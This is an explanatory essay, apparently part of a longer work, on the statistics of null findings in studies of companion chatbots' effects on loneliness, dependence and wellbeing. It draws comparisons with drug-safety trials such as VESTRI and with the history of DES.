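Some researchers report a Bayes factor as evidence for a null hypothesis. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In their experiment on chatting and journaling, Ho and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 0.21 for dependence on AI, which means the data were 4.8 times (1 ÷ 0.21) as probable if chatting had no effect on dependence as if it had one. They called this moderate evidence for the null and concluded that the chats had not increased students' sense of dependency.

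A Bayes factor measures how much the data should change the odds of an effect, not the probability that the chatbot is harmless. To get a probability, a reader has to multiply the Bayes factor by the odds they would have given beforehand, then convert the result. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of an effect at 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or 17 percent. Someone who had thought an effect four times as likely as no effect would now have odds of 4 × 0.21, or 0.84 to 1, which is still a 46 percent chance.

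The answer also depends on which effect sizes the null is tested against. Ho and colleagues used the default setting in their software, JASP, which spreads probability over a very wide range of effects and puts half of it on effects larger than 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. Few people would expect a week of brief chats to change dependence that much, so the null was compared with an alternative that made poor predictions.

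A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The observed difference was 0.11, in the direction of more dependence after chatting, and with 52 students the standard error is 1/√52, or 0.139. The observed result is 0.81 standard errors from zero, 2.8 from an effect of 0.5, and only about 0.1 from an effect of 0.1. The height of the bell curve at each distance gives the relative probability of the data:

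- If the alternative is a harm of exactly 0.5, the data favour no effect by about 36 to 1.
- If the alternative is a harm of exactly 0.1, the data favour the harm by about 1.4 to 1, which is next to no evidence either way.

So the experiment provides good evidence against a large effect on dependence over five days, but almost none against a small one. The 90 percent confidence interval, from −0.12 to 0.34, supports the same conclusion and is harder to misread.

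Harms and Lakens found a similar gap between methods when they analysed invented data on meditation and back pain. The difference between groups easily passed an equivalence test with the 9-millimetre margin. The Bayes factor, which compared no effect with the fairly large benefit suggested by earlier research on talking treatments, favoured the null by only 2.95 to 1. The two results are compatible because the methods compared different hypotheses. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) adapted the Bayes factor to trials that use a margin, which brings the two approaches closer together.

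### VESTRI: a safety trial in children with a preset margin

Drug regulators have more practice with margins than psychologists do. One of the clearest examples involving children is VESTRI, a trial of salmeterol, a long-acting beta-agonist that treats asthma by keeping the muscles around the airways relaxed. Many patients take salmeterol in a single inhaler with a steroid, such as fluticasone, that reduces inflammation in the lungs.

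The worry began with adults. NEJM Journal Watch describes a 2006 study of more than 26,000 patients in which more people died of asthma on salmeterol from its own inhaler than on a placebo. About half of the patients also used a steroid, but the study could not establish whether the steroid protected them. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled the available trials and found more serious asthma events among patients taking drugs of this type, with the highest risk in children aged 4 to 11. The increase seemed smaller or absent when patients also took a steroid, but few trials had included young children.

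The FDA (2011) therefore required manufacturers to run five randomised trials comparing the combination with a steroid alone. Four would each enrol 11,700 adults and adolescents, and the fifth would enrol 6,200 children. Each patient would take the treatment for six months, and the main outcome would be a serious asthma event, meaning death, hospitalisation or the insertion of a breathing tube.

Stempel (2016) reported the results of VESTRI, the children's trial. GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the combination inhaler, paid for the trial, and its staff helped design and analyze it. An independent committee monitored safety, and the specialists who judged whether events were due to asthma did not know which treatment each child had received.

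The trial would show non-inferiority if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio fell below the margin of 2.675. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so 1 means equal risk and 2 means double the risk. The planners expected 0.7 percent of the children on fluticasone alone to have a serious event in six months, so the margin allowed for a rise to about 1.9 percent, or 12 more children per 1,000.

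The margin of 2.675 is generous. Stempel explains that it reflected the event rate in the FDA's 2008 analysis, as well as the number of children and the time the trial would need. For 90 percent power, the number of events required is about 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² divided by the square of the margin's natural logarithm, so a smaller margin requires a larger trial. The logarithm of 2.675 is 0.984, which gives 43 events, or about 6,200 children at an event rate of 0.7 percent. To rule out a 25 percent increase, the trial would have needed about 840 events and 120,000 children.

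Of the 6,208 children in the analysis, 27 in the combination group and 21 in the fluticasone group had a serious event, all of them hospitalisations. The hazard ratio was 1.28 (95 percent interval 0.73 to 2.27), so the trial met its target. That interval corresponds to a range from about 2 fewer to about 9 more children hospitalised per 1,000 than in the fluticasone group.

VESTRI therefore made it unlikely that adding salmeterol much more than doubled the risk. It did not show that the risk stayed the same, and its best estimate was a 28 percent increase. If the combination had doubled the risk, a trial of this design would still have passed about one time in five. Stempel nevertheless concluded that the combination "did not result in a higher risk" of severe asthma events. The FDA (2017) was more careful, noting that the trials were "not designed to show that there is no increase in risk".

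The agency still removed its most prominent warning, about asthma-related death, from the combination inhalers, and kept it on inhalers containing only a drug of salmeterol's type. Besides VESTRI, it had evidence from three trials of some 35,000 patients aged 12 and over, which gave a pooled hazard ratio of 1.10 and a much narrower interval, from 0.85 to 1.44. The combination also reduced asthma attacks in these older patients. In VESTRI, 8.5 percent of children on the combination had a severe attack, compared with 10.0 percent on fluticasone alone, though that difference could have been due to chance. A regulator can reasonably tolerate some uncertainty about harm when a treatment helps people breathe. The case for such a wide margin would be weaker for a chatbot that mainly entertains children.

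The way GlaxoSmithKline ran the trial also made the result more credible. Poor execution usually makes two groups look more alike, which hides harm in an ordinary trial and helps a product pass a non-inferiority test. If half the children in a chatbot group stopped chatting, or the comparison group secretly used chatbots, any measured harm would shrink towards zero. In VESTRI, dose counters on the inhalers showed that the typical child took 94 percent of the doses. More than 700 children stopped treatment early, but the investigators followed all but four of the 6,208 to the end.

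The trial left out children with a history of life-threatening or unstable asthma, so doctors had good evidence about children like those in the trial but much less about the children most likely to die of asthma. In an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Adding salmeterol to steroids didn't boost kids' serious asthma events*, Andrew Bush and Urs Frey called the findings reassuring for "the unusual child with asthma" who needs more than a steroid. They also warned that doctors were increasingly prescribing combination inhalers as a first treatment, which is never appropriate for children.

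## Whom and what kinds of use do the trials leave out?

VESTRI left out the children most likely to die of asthma, and the chatbot trials have a similar weakness on a larger scale. They enrolled adults, gave them a chatbot they had not asked for and had them use it for a few minutes a day. These trials could find no effect even if a chatbot harms some people, because the average may hide the harm or those people may never have taken part.

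### How an average of zero can hide harm

Suppose a companion chatbot makes one teenager in ten lonelier by 9 points on the invented loneliness scale, which has a standard deviation of 10 points, and makes each of the other nine less lonely by 1 point. The average change is (9 − 9 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0. A very large trial would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, yet among a million users 100,000 would be lonelier by almost a full standard deviation. If the harm struck at random, the standard deviation in the chatbot group would rise from 10 to about 10.4, a faint clue that would take about 4,200 people per group to detect with 80 percent power.

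Some evidence suggests that real effects differ between people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between AI companions and higher wellbeing was strongest among lonely people. These are associations and may partly reflect who takes up a chatbot in each place.

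### Why subgroup differences need so many people

One remedy is to analyse vulnerable people separately. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, advises researchers to test whether the effects in two subgroups differ, rather than whether either effect is significant on its own. It cites a survey of 50 trial reports, 35 of which included subgroup analyses. Only 42 percent of those 35 tested for a difference between subgroups.

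Such a difference, which statisticians call an interaction, is hard to detect. Suppose half the participants are lonely at the start. The standard error of the effect within each half is √2 times as large as for the whole trial, and subtracting one half's effect from the other's multiplies it by √2 again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall effect, so estimating the difference as precisely takes four times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), also assumes that the difference is half as large as the overall effect, which raises the requirement to 16 times as many. Under that assumption, a trial with 80 percent power for the overall effect would detect the difference only about one time in ten.

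| What the trial must detect with 80 percent power | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| An overall effect of d = 0.2 | 784 |
| A difference of 0.2 between two equal subgroups | 3,136 |
| A difference of 0.2 between one-tenth of participants and the rest | about 8,700 |
| A difference of 0.1 between two equal subgroups | 12,544 |

How much larger a trial must be to detect a difference between subgroups depends on the pattern of effects. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a cancer trial that would need 120 patients per group to detect an overall effect, but 449 per group to detect a difference in that effect between low-grade and high-grade tumours. When a chatbot helps some people and harms others, the difference between subgroups can be larger than the average effect and easier to detect. In the loneliness example, the difference is one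 standard deviation, but a trial with 100 teenagers per group would still have only about a 56 percent chance of detecting it, and only if the researchers knew which tenth of the teenagers to examine.

Guingrich and Graziano used measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions to divide their chatbot group into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others. The two subgroups did not differ significantly in how much they thought Replika had affected their relationships, which the researchers said "complicates the concern" about vulnerable users. But with 31 and 47 people, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.65, so this null finding is very weak evidence against that concern. Testing whether Replika changed loneliness differently for vulnerable people would mean dividing the word-game group as well, which raises the minimum detectable effect to about 0.92.

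### Who is missing, and how they went missing

Most trials leave out minors because adults are quicker and cheaper to recruit. Researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and the online panels that supply most participants, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, sign up adults.

**People in crisis.** Ethics boards usually expect researchers to exclude people at immediate risk or to intervene when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. These safeguards are right, but when researchers intervene, the trial tests the chatbot combined with human support. The people excluded may also be among the heaviest users. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively.

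**People who sought out a companion.** Random assignment gives a chatbot to people who might never have chosen one. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, while 40 of 65 in the other group said they had kept playing word games. The researchers took this as evidence that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. That conclusion is reasonable for paid volunteers, but people who download a companion because they want one may respond differently.

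The trials leave out people who talk to an AI for hours. An ethics board might well refuse to let researchers assign three hours a day, and few panel members would agree to that much.

Dropout removes more people from the same groups. The MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Its rules excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which someone having a terrible week is quite likely to do. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the word-game group, and the main analysis covered only those who stayed. If those 12 had each become one standard deviation lonelier, including them would have raised the chatbot group's average loneliness by 12 ÷ 90, or 0.13 standard deviations. That is more than the strictest margin in the previous section.

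It is hard to guess which way dropout biases the results. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) resurveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of the original 1,182 answered. The odds of returning were about 37 percent lower for each standard deviation of more intense use at the start. But people with lower wellbeing were more likely to return, whereas the usual worry is that they drop out. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they acknowledge that it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

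### What a survey of Character.AI users adds

Surveys can reach people who chose an AI companion for themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, about half of them for more than a year. Only 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

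Overall, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. But at a given intensity, people who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it more. This widening is less certain because it appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for use, but not when they classified them by how they described the relationship.

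The researchers also tested whether the link between companionship use and wellbeing differed in strength for people with few close friends and relatives. They found no significant difference and reported that the result passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10. But their 95 percent interval for the same coefficient, −0.14 to 0.28, extends beyond that margin in both directions. Unless the margin and the interval are on different scales, the data don't settle whether the link differs for this group.

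The survey measured everyone once, so it cannot show that anybody's wellbeing fell. Stanford HAI's publicity for the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is less careful and quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The paper itself allows for another possible explanation, that people who are already unwell turn to companions more.

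This probably explains at least part of the gap. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, and in the Chinese study that Nagata and colleagues describe, distress came first. In the follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues, earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing. Continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so it is unclear which came first.

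In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults and found evidence that the influence also runs the other way. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. They urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. Selection clearly matters, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole association, and these surveys don't establish whether companionship use is harmful.

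### What young adolescents make of a warm chatbot

Those Character.AI surveys included only adults. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) is one of the few experiments with younger users. It recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot helped a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote like a friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent version, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings.

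Of the 253 adolescents who chose one style or rated both equally, 67 percent preferred the relational chatbot and 14 percent the transparent one. They rated the relational chatbot more trustworthy and, above all, emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale). Because each child rated both versions, differences between children cannot explain this result, but the two texts may have differed in more than the intended style.

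Kim and colleagues concluded that adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.082). But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the significant one for trust (3.95 and 3.64). Adolescents may well have found the transparent style less helpful, which matters if designers are to adopt it as a safety measure with no drawbacks.

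Adolescents who preferred the relational style were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, by about 0.64 standard deviations, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The results suggest which adolescents a warm chatbot attracts, but they do not show how using one affects them, because participants did not use a chatbot during the experiment and the researchers did not measure dependence.

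### When can adult results stand in for children's?

Drug regulators face this question whenever companies have tested a medicine mainly in adults. In 2024, an international council of regulators and drug companies adopted ICH E11A, a guideline on paediatric extrapolation. It allows adult evidence to support a drug's use in children to the extent that the disease, the response to the drug and the exposure to it are similar in adults and children. The weaker the case for similarity, the more new data regulators need from children.

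A companion chatbot treats no disease, so the nearest equivalent to a similar condition is a state the chatbot might worsen, such as loneliness or depression. Both occur at every age, but many mental disorders begin in the early teens, when friendships are also changing fast. Results from 40-year-olds with settled friendships are a poor guide to the effects on 13-year-olds who are still learning how to make friends.

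There is little evidence that adolescents and adults respond similarly to chatbots. Parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment chose the transparent style twice as often as their children did, but they were choosing for the child, so this does not show that the two age groups respond differently. Researchers could run the same short trial in both groups and compare the effects, but they would need a large sample because this comparison also tests an interaction.

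Current trials most plainly fail the exposure condition. Doctors can adjust a child's dose until the level of a drug in the blood matches an adult's. But a chatbot's "dose" includes the minutes of use, the time of night, the topic and whether the chatbot plays a boyfriend. A trial that assigns ten minutes of conversation a day is weak evidence about the effects of two hours of romantic role-play. Companies also give teenagers versions of their products that may be safer but differ from those tested with adults.

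For these reasons, a null finding in adults should carry little weight for children. With asthma, for example, adult data alone would have understated the risk to young children. A harm found in adults carries more weight, because it gives a reason to suspect the same harm in children until someone has checked.

### Should researchers run trials with minors?

The best argument for including children in trials is that millions of them already use chatbots, often without anyone watching and with no comparison group. Excluding them from research protects the few who would have taken part, while the rest go on using products that nobody has tested on people their age.

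A child cannot fully weigh the risk of becoming attached to a machine. American rules generally allow research that exposes children to more than minimal risk only under narrow conditions, chiefly when the child may benefit directly. It would be hard to justify testing for harm by giving a companion chatbot to a 12-year-old who has never used one.

Two other designs avoid most of that problem. In one, researchers would recruit teenagers who already use companions heavily and randomly assign half of them to cut back. This would also test the rival explanation, because if heavy use is only a symptom of distress, cutting back should not help. Some teenagers may rely on the chatbot, so the reduction should be gradual, with someone checking on them. A null finding would still be ambiguous if many participants kept up their heavy use without reporting it, or if the harm persisted after they cut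 back.

Researchers could instead assign existing users to their usual chatbot or to a version designed to be safer, such as one with the transparent style or a time limit. This exposes nobody to more risk than they already run, provided that researchers have no strong prior reason to think the usual version is dangerous. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, though, such a trial could only compare the two versions, not show that either is safe.

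Requiring parental permission can bias recruitment in both designs. Parents who sign the form probably know about the chatbot and take an interest in it. Teenagers who hide a companion chatbot from a family they don't get on with are unlikely to enrol, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such teenagers may be the most drawn to a warm chatbot. Ethics boards can sometimes waive parental permission for low-risk research, but a trial that asks distressed teenagers to give up a source of comfort would rarely qualify.

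## How long must a study run to catch delayed harm?

A study has to run at least as long as the harm takes to appear, and for most psychological harms from chatbots nobody knows how long that is. The main trials of chatbots used for companionship lasted four weeks or less, which can be long enough to detect harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a 28-day trial of 12,365 French adults in which people assigned to personal conversations with a chatbot became lonelier than people who went about their normal days. But a null finding after four weeks is evidence only about harm that would have appeared by then.

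### Why harm can take time to appear

Some harm builds up with exposure, as lung damage does with smoking. A teenager who chats with a companion for two hours every evening might drift away from friends after missing a hundred evenings with them, but not after missing one. If this hypothesis is right, total hours of use matter more than the length of the study. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chatted for about two and a half hours each over the whole study. The teenager would chat for 730 hours in a year, nearly 300 times as much.

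Other harm follows exposure only after a delay, sometimes after the exposure has stopped. In *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences*, a study of 3,171 adolescents, those who were lonely at both 12 and 14 had more symptoms of depression and anxiety at 16 than those who were never lonely. The pattern was similar for those who first became lonely at 14. If a chatbot made a 14-year-old lonelier, depression might follow two years later, although the loneliness in the study may not have caused the later symptoms. Even if it did, a four-week trial could detect only the rise in loneliness.

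Exposure can also cause harm at one stage of development that it would not cause at another. Suppose a 12-year-old learns about friendship from a companion chatbot that always gives in, and at 18 finds ordinary disagreements unbearable. A 40-year-old using the same chatbot might not be harmed. This example is speculative, and a longer study of adults would not test it. Nagata and colleagues argue that chatbots are worth studying in adolescence because identity, relationships and control of emotions are still changing, but they describe the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

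These possibilities require different studies. Researchers need to study people with heavy exposure to find cumulative harm, follow people after they stop using the chatbot to find delayed harm, and compare similar use at different ages to find a sensitive period.

### How much of the harm a short study sees

Suppose that half of the people whom a chatbot will eventually harm show the harm within six months, and that cases appear at a constant rate, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining cases appears every month. The share visible after t days is then

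1 − 0.5^(t/183)

For a 28-day study, t/183 is 0.153, and 0.5 to that power is 0.90. The study sees about 10 percent of the eventual cases.

If the chatbot eventually harmed 50 of every 1,000 users, about five of those cases would appear by day 28 in a trial with 1,000 chatbot users. Suppose 20 people in each group of 1,000 would also develop the same problem during that month for other reasons. The researchers would then be comparing 25 cases with 20, and would have about an 11 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

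The answer changes a great deal with the assumed timing:

| Length of study | Half of cases within six months | No cases for three months, then half by six months | Half of cases within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 months | 29% | 0% | 3% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 1 year | 75% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 years | 94% | 99% | 24% |

Each column assumes a constant rate once cases begin to appear. A first month without cases fits all three columns, so researchers cannot use it to tell which one applies. A longer study can still miss effects that fade. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the difference in the desire to connect was significant after one and two weeks but not after three, so a single measurement at the end would have missed it.

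### Two medicines whose effects took years to measure

From 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, an estimated 5 to 10 million Americans took it or were exposed to it in the womb. In 1971 researchers linked it to clear cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix, in young women whose mothers had taken it. Daughters exposed in the womb had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing this cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk, and their risk remained raised into their 40s and 50s.

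A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth, or the daughters until they were ten, would almost certainly have found no cancers of this kind. Doctors made the connection partly because the cancer was so rare. Other women had about one-fortieth of the daughters' risk, or roughly 1 in 40,000, so even a handful of young patients stood out. Depression is common among teenagers, so if chatbots caused one extra case per 1,000 users ten years later, no individual doctor would notice.

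DES also caused common problems. By age 45, 33 percent of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15 percent of unexposed women, and 53 percent had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 18 percent. A large study of the daughters as children would have missed these problems too, because they could not appear until the daughters tried to have children. Similarly, if companion chatbots affect how people manage romantic relationships, a study of 12-year-olds will not detect the effect until those children begin having such relationships.

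Children grow a little more slowly when they start taking inhaled steroids, the drugs that every child in the VESTRI asthma trial took. Researchers could foresee the question of how this would affect height over time, but a few months of measurements couldn't show whether the children would catch up, stay slightly behind or fall further behind with every year of treatment. The Childhood Asthma Management Program, a North American trial that gave some children a daily inhaled steroid for several years, answered much of this question by measuring the participants again as adults. Those who had taken the steroid were slightly shorter on average than those who had taken a placebo. The gap had opened early in treatment and had not kept widening.

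The long follow-up was able to rule out both the most reassuring forecast and the most alarming one because the researchers had assigned the treatment at random and knew from the start which outcome to track. Researchers studying chatbots would have much less to guide their choice of outcome, since no measure of a child's social development is as simple as height.

### What drug regulators require

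Drug regulators approve medicines without waiting for data on adult height. For drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions, they use ICH E1, a guideline from the same international council as the guideline on children described earlier. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) gives the usual numbers, from which the last column below is calculated.

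| Length of treatment | People treated | Rate at which the chance of seeing at least one case is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | about 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | at least 100 | about 1 in 33 |

If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, regulators can be reasonably confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 percent a year. A rate of 3 percent among a million users would be 30,000 people a year. The guideline states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000.

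Kirk and colleagues' main chatbot trial had 2,028 people, more than the total of 1,500, but none of them used the assigned chatbot for as long as six weeks. No trial described so far comes close to the six-month or one-year numbers.

The guideline allows small long-term groups because most reactions to drugs first appear within a few months, but nobody has shown this for the psychological effects of chatbots. It calls for more people or longer studies when there is a specific reason to expect late effects. Larger trials may also be needed under the guideline when a drug could add to a problem that is already common or when its benefit is small. At least the concern about common problems applies to a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers, because depression and loneliness are widespread at that age, so the standard numbers would be a minimum.

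### What the longer chatbot studies found

Several studies have followed people for six months or more, but in all of them the participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

The study with the most repeated measurements is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The researchers surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart, and 979 people completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent had used chatbots socially. The rise in isolation described in the previous section appeared four months after increased chatbot use, and isolation also predicted more use. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than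 Talking to a Chatbot*, that both effects were small, and he cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives might cause both.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in the broader measure of social connection because that measure captures a more stable self-image. If she is right, a longer study might still find a decline. It is also possible that the single question about isolation picked up passing moods, or that one result in an exploratory analysis was due to chance. Although the surveys spanned a year, the analysis mainly tested for effects from one survey to the next, so it could easily have missed harm that takes a year to develop.

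Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, on average a year apart. Earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing, but the direct estimate leaves out any effect that works through continued use. For intensity of use, the direct coefficient was −0.03, meaning that wellbeing was 0.03 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of earlier use. Its p-value of 0.509 implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.12 to 0.06, so a modest harm remains possible. The path through continued use added another −0.03, so the total association between earlier intensity of use and wellbeing a year later was about −0.06.

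The team measured both continued use and later wellbeing in the second survey, so they simulated people's use at points between the surveys to test how much the timing mattered. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. We would expect this if people chat more while they feel low, but also if chatting causes harm quickly. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which fits the hypothesis about missed evenings. However, the team asked about this only in the second survey, so they could not establish whether the heavier use or the reduced time with others came first.

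The study also started late. When Zhang and colleagues first surveyed these users, 84 percent had been on the platform for more than three months and half for more than a year. If the chatbot had lowered their wellbeing in the first few weeks, the first survey would already reflect the drop, and adjusting for wellbeing at that survey would remove it from the results. People who had been harmed and quit before then would not be in the study. Comparing newer users with long-standing ones in a single survey does not solve this. As *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out, long experience with a platform "does not make an observational comparison longitudinal".

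Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used old social media posts to deal with the late start. They found Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting histories but discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, voice assistants, or no AI assistants at all. This is a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial by finding a comparison group instead of assigning one. They compared the change in each group so that lasting differences between the groups would cancel out.

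After joining the forums, Replika users expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts relative to all three comparison groups. Most of the loneliness gap seems to come from declines in the comparison groups, where the reported average change was −0.30 to −0.47, compared with 0.03 among Replika users. Whether Replika did harm then depends on whether its users would otherwise have improved as much as the others did. Someone who downloads a companion after a bereavement may have had an ordinary year beforehand, and matching on that year cannot account for the loss. The matching also left differences of up to 0.23 standard deviations between groups, which is within the usual limit but as large as many of the effects at issue. The team dated exposure from a person's first forum post, which may have come long after the first chat. The study justifies further investigation, but it does not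 show that Replika makes people suicidal.

The main null finding on adolescents comes from *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese study that Nagata and colleagues describe. It followed 3,843 pupils, aged 13 on average, from the spring to the autumn term of 2022. Depression in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn (coefficient 0.104), but dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression in autumn (0.018, p = 0.188). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the second coefficient of about −0.01 to 0.045. Huang and colleagues classed coefficients from 0.03 to 0.07 as small, so their data are compatible with a small harm but not a medium one.

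That result is fairly precise, but it applies to the technology of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so in the spring survey "AI" must have meant mostly voice assistants such as Siri. The study gives good evidence that dependence on those assistants did not noticeably deepen depression within about half a year, but it provides very little evidence about a companion that remembers a child's secrets. Huang and colleagues limited their own conclusion to the time, writing that panic about AI dependence was "currently unnecessary".

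Two three-survey studies of students show how hard it can be to interpret even a clear pattern. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. They were also more socially anxious, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness one survey later. If these links are causal, part of the harm appears after the benefit, so a study with only two surveys might find just the benefit. In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, students who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was linked to less anxiety. The researchers warned against concluding that dependence is protective, partly because their scale may have identified students who were simply more engaged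 in their work.

### When the product changes before the results arrive

DES was the same molecule in 1971 as in 1940, but a chatbot company can replace its model several times without telling researchers who are still collecting data. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation between their surveys. Even short trials go out of date quickly because analysis and publication take time. The UBC trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student appeared in 2026, but according to 404 Media its chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

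Suppose a company replaces a model after six months, new users arrive steadily throughout, and half of the eventual cases of harm appear within six months of a person's first use. Among users who are eventually harmed, half of those who joined on the first day would show the harm before the replacement, but almost none of those who joined on the last day would. The average across all joining dates is 28 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the cases would therefore appear while people were using the next model. That model might be blamed for them, or it might look no worse than its predecessor because both had the same problem.

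Some findings should still hold when the model changes because they are about the users. Distress predicted later dependence among Chinese pupils who used voice assistants, and isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later among Western adults. The next model will very likely attract lonely people too. Findings about a feature, such as warmth or memory, also carry over better than findings about a brand, if the new product has the feature to a similar degree. Kirk and colleagues' trial is useful here because they varied only the warmth of a single model.

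A null finding is harder to apply to later versions of a product than a finding of harm. It applies to the combination of product features and user habits at the time of the study, and a new version may be more engaging, add a voice or remember more. A harm may also disappear if the company fixes its cause, but then the company can identify the change and test it. A null finding doesn't show which feature kept users safe, so nobody knows which changes would matter.

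Companies could narrow this gap by introducing a new version to a random half of users a few months before the rest. Comparing the two groups would show whether the versions differ on outcomes that change within those months, and so whether long-term results on the old version still apply. The method can't detect slower harms, and delaying an urgent safety fix to use it would be unwise. Changing a companion may also upset people. Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey averaged 5 out of 7 in agreeing that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. A rise in distress just after the switch could therefore come from losing the old version rather than from harm caused by the new one.

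Study results can still help a product's users after the product is gone. Since 1992, the National Cancer Institute and its partners have followed more than 21,000 mothers, daughters and sons in families exposed to DES, even though the FDA had told doctors two decades earlier to stop prescribing it in pregnancy. Researchers traced many exposures through medical records, and without them it may be impossible to confirm that a woman took the drug. Researchers could study today's teenagers in the same way only if companies recorded which version of a product each person used, at what age and for how long.

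## What do zero cases say about rare, severe outcomes?

Some harms are so rare that even a long trial will probably contain no cases. If nobody in a study attempts suicide or develops delusions, readers can conclude that these events are uncommon among people like the participants. How low a rate they can infer depends mainly on how many people the researchers followed.

### The rule of three

Suppose each user has the same small probability, p, of a severe event during a study. The chance that one user escapes it is 1 − p. If users' outcomes are independent, the chance that all n of them escape it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5 percent:

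(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

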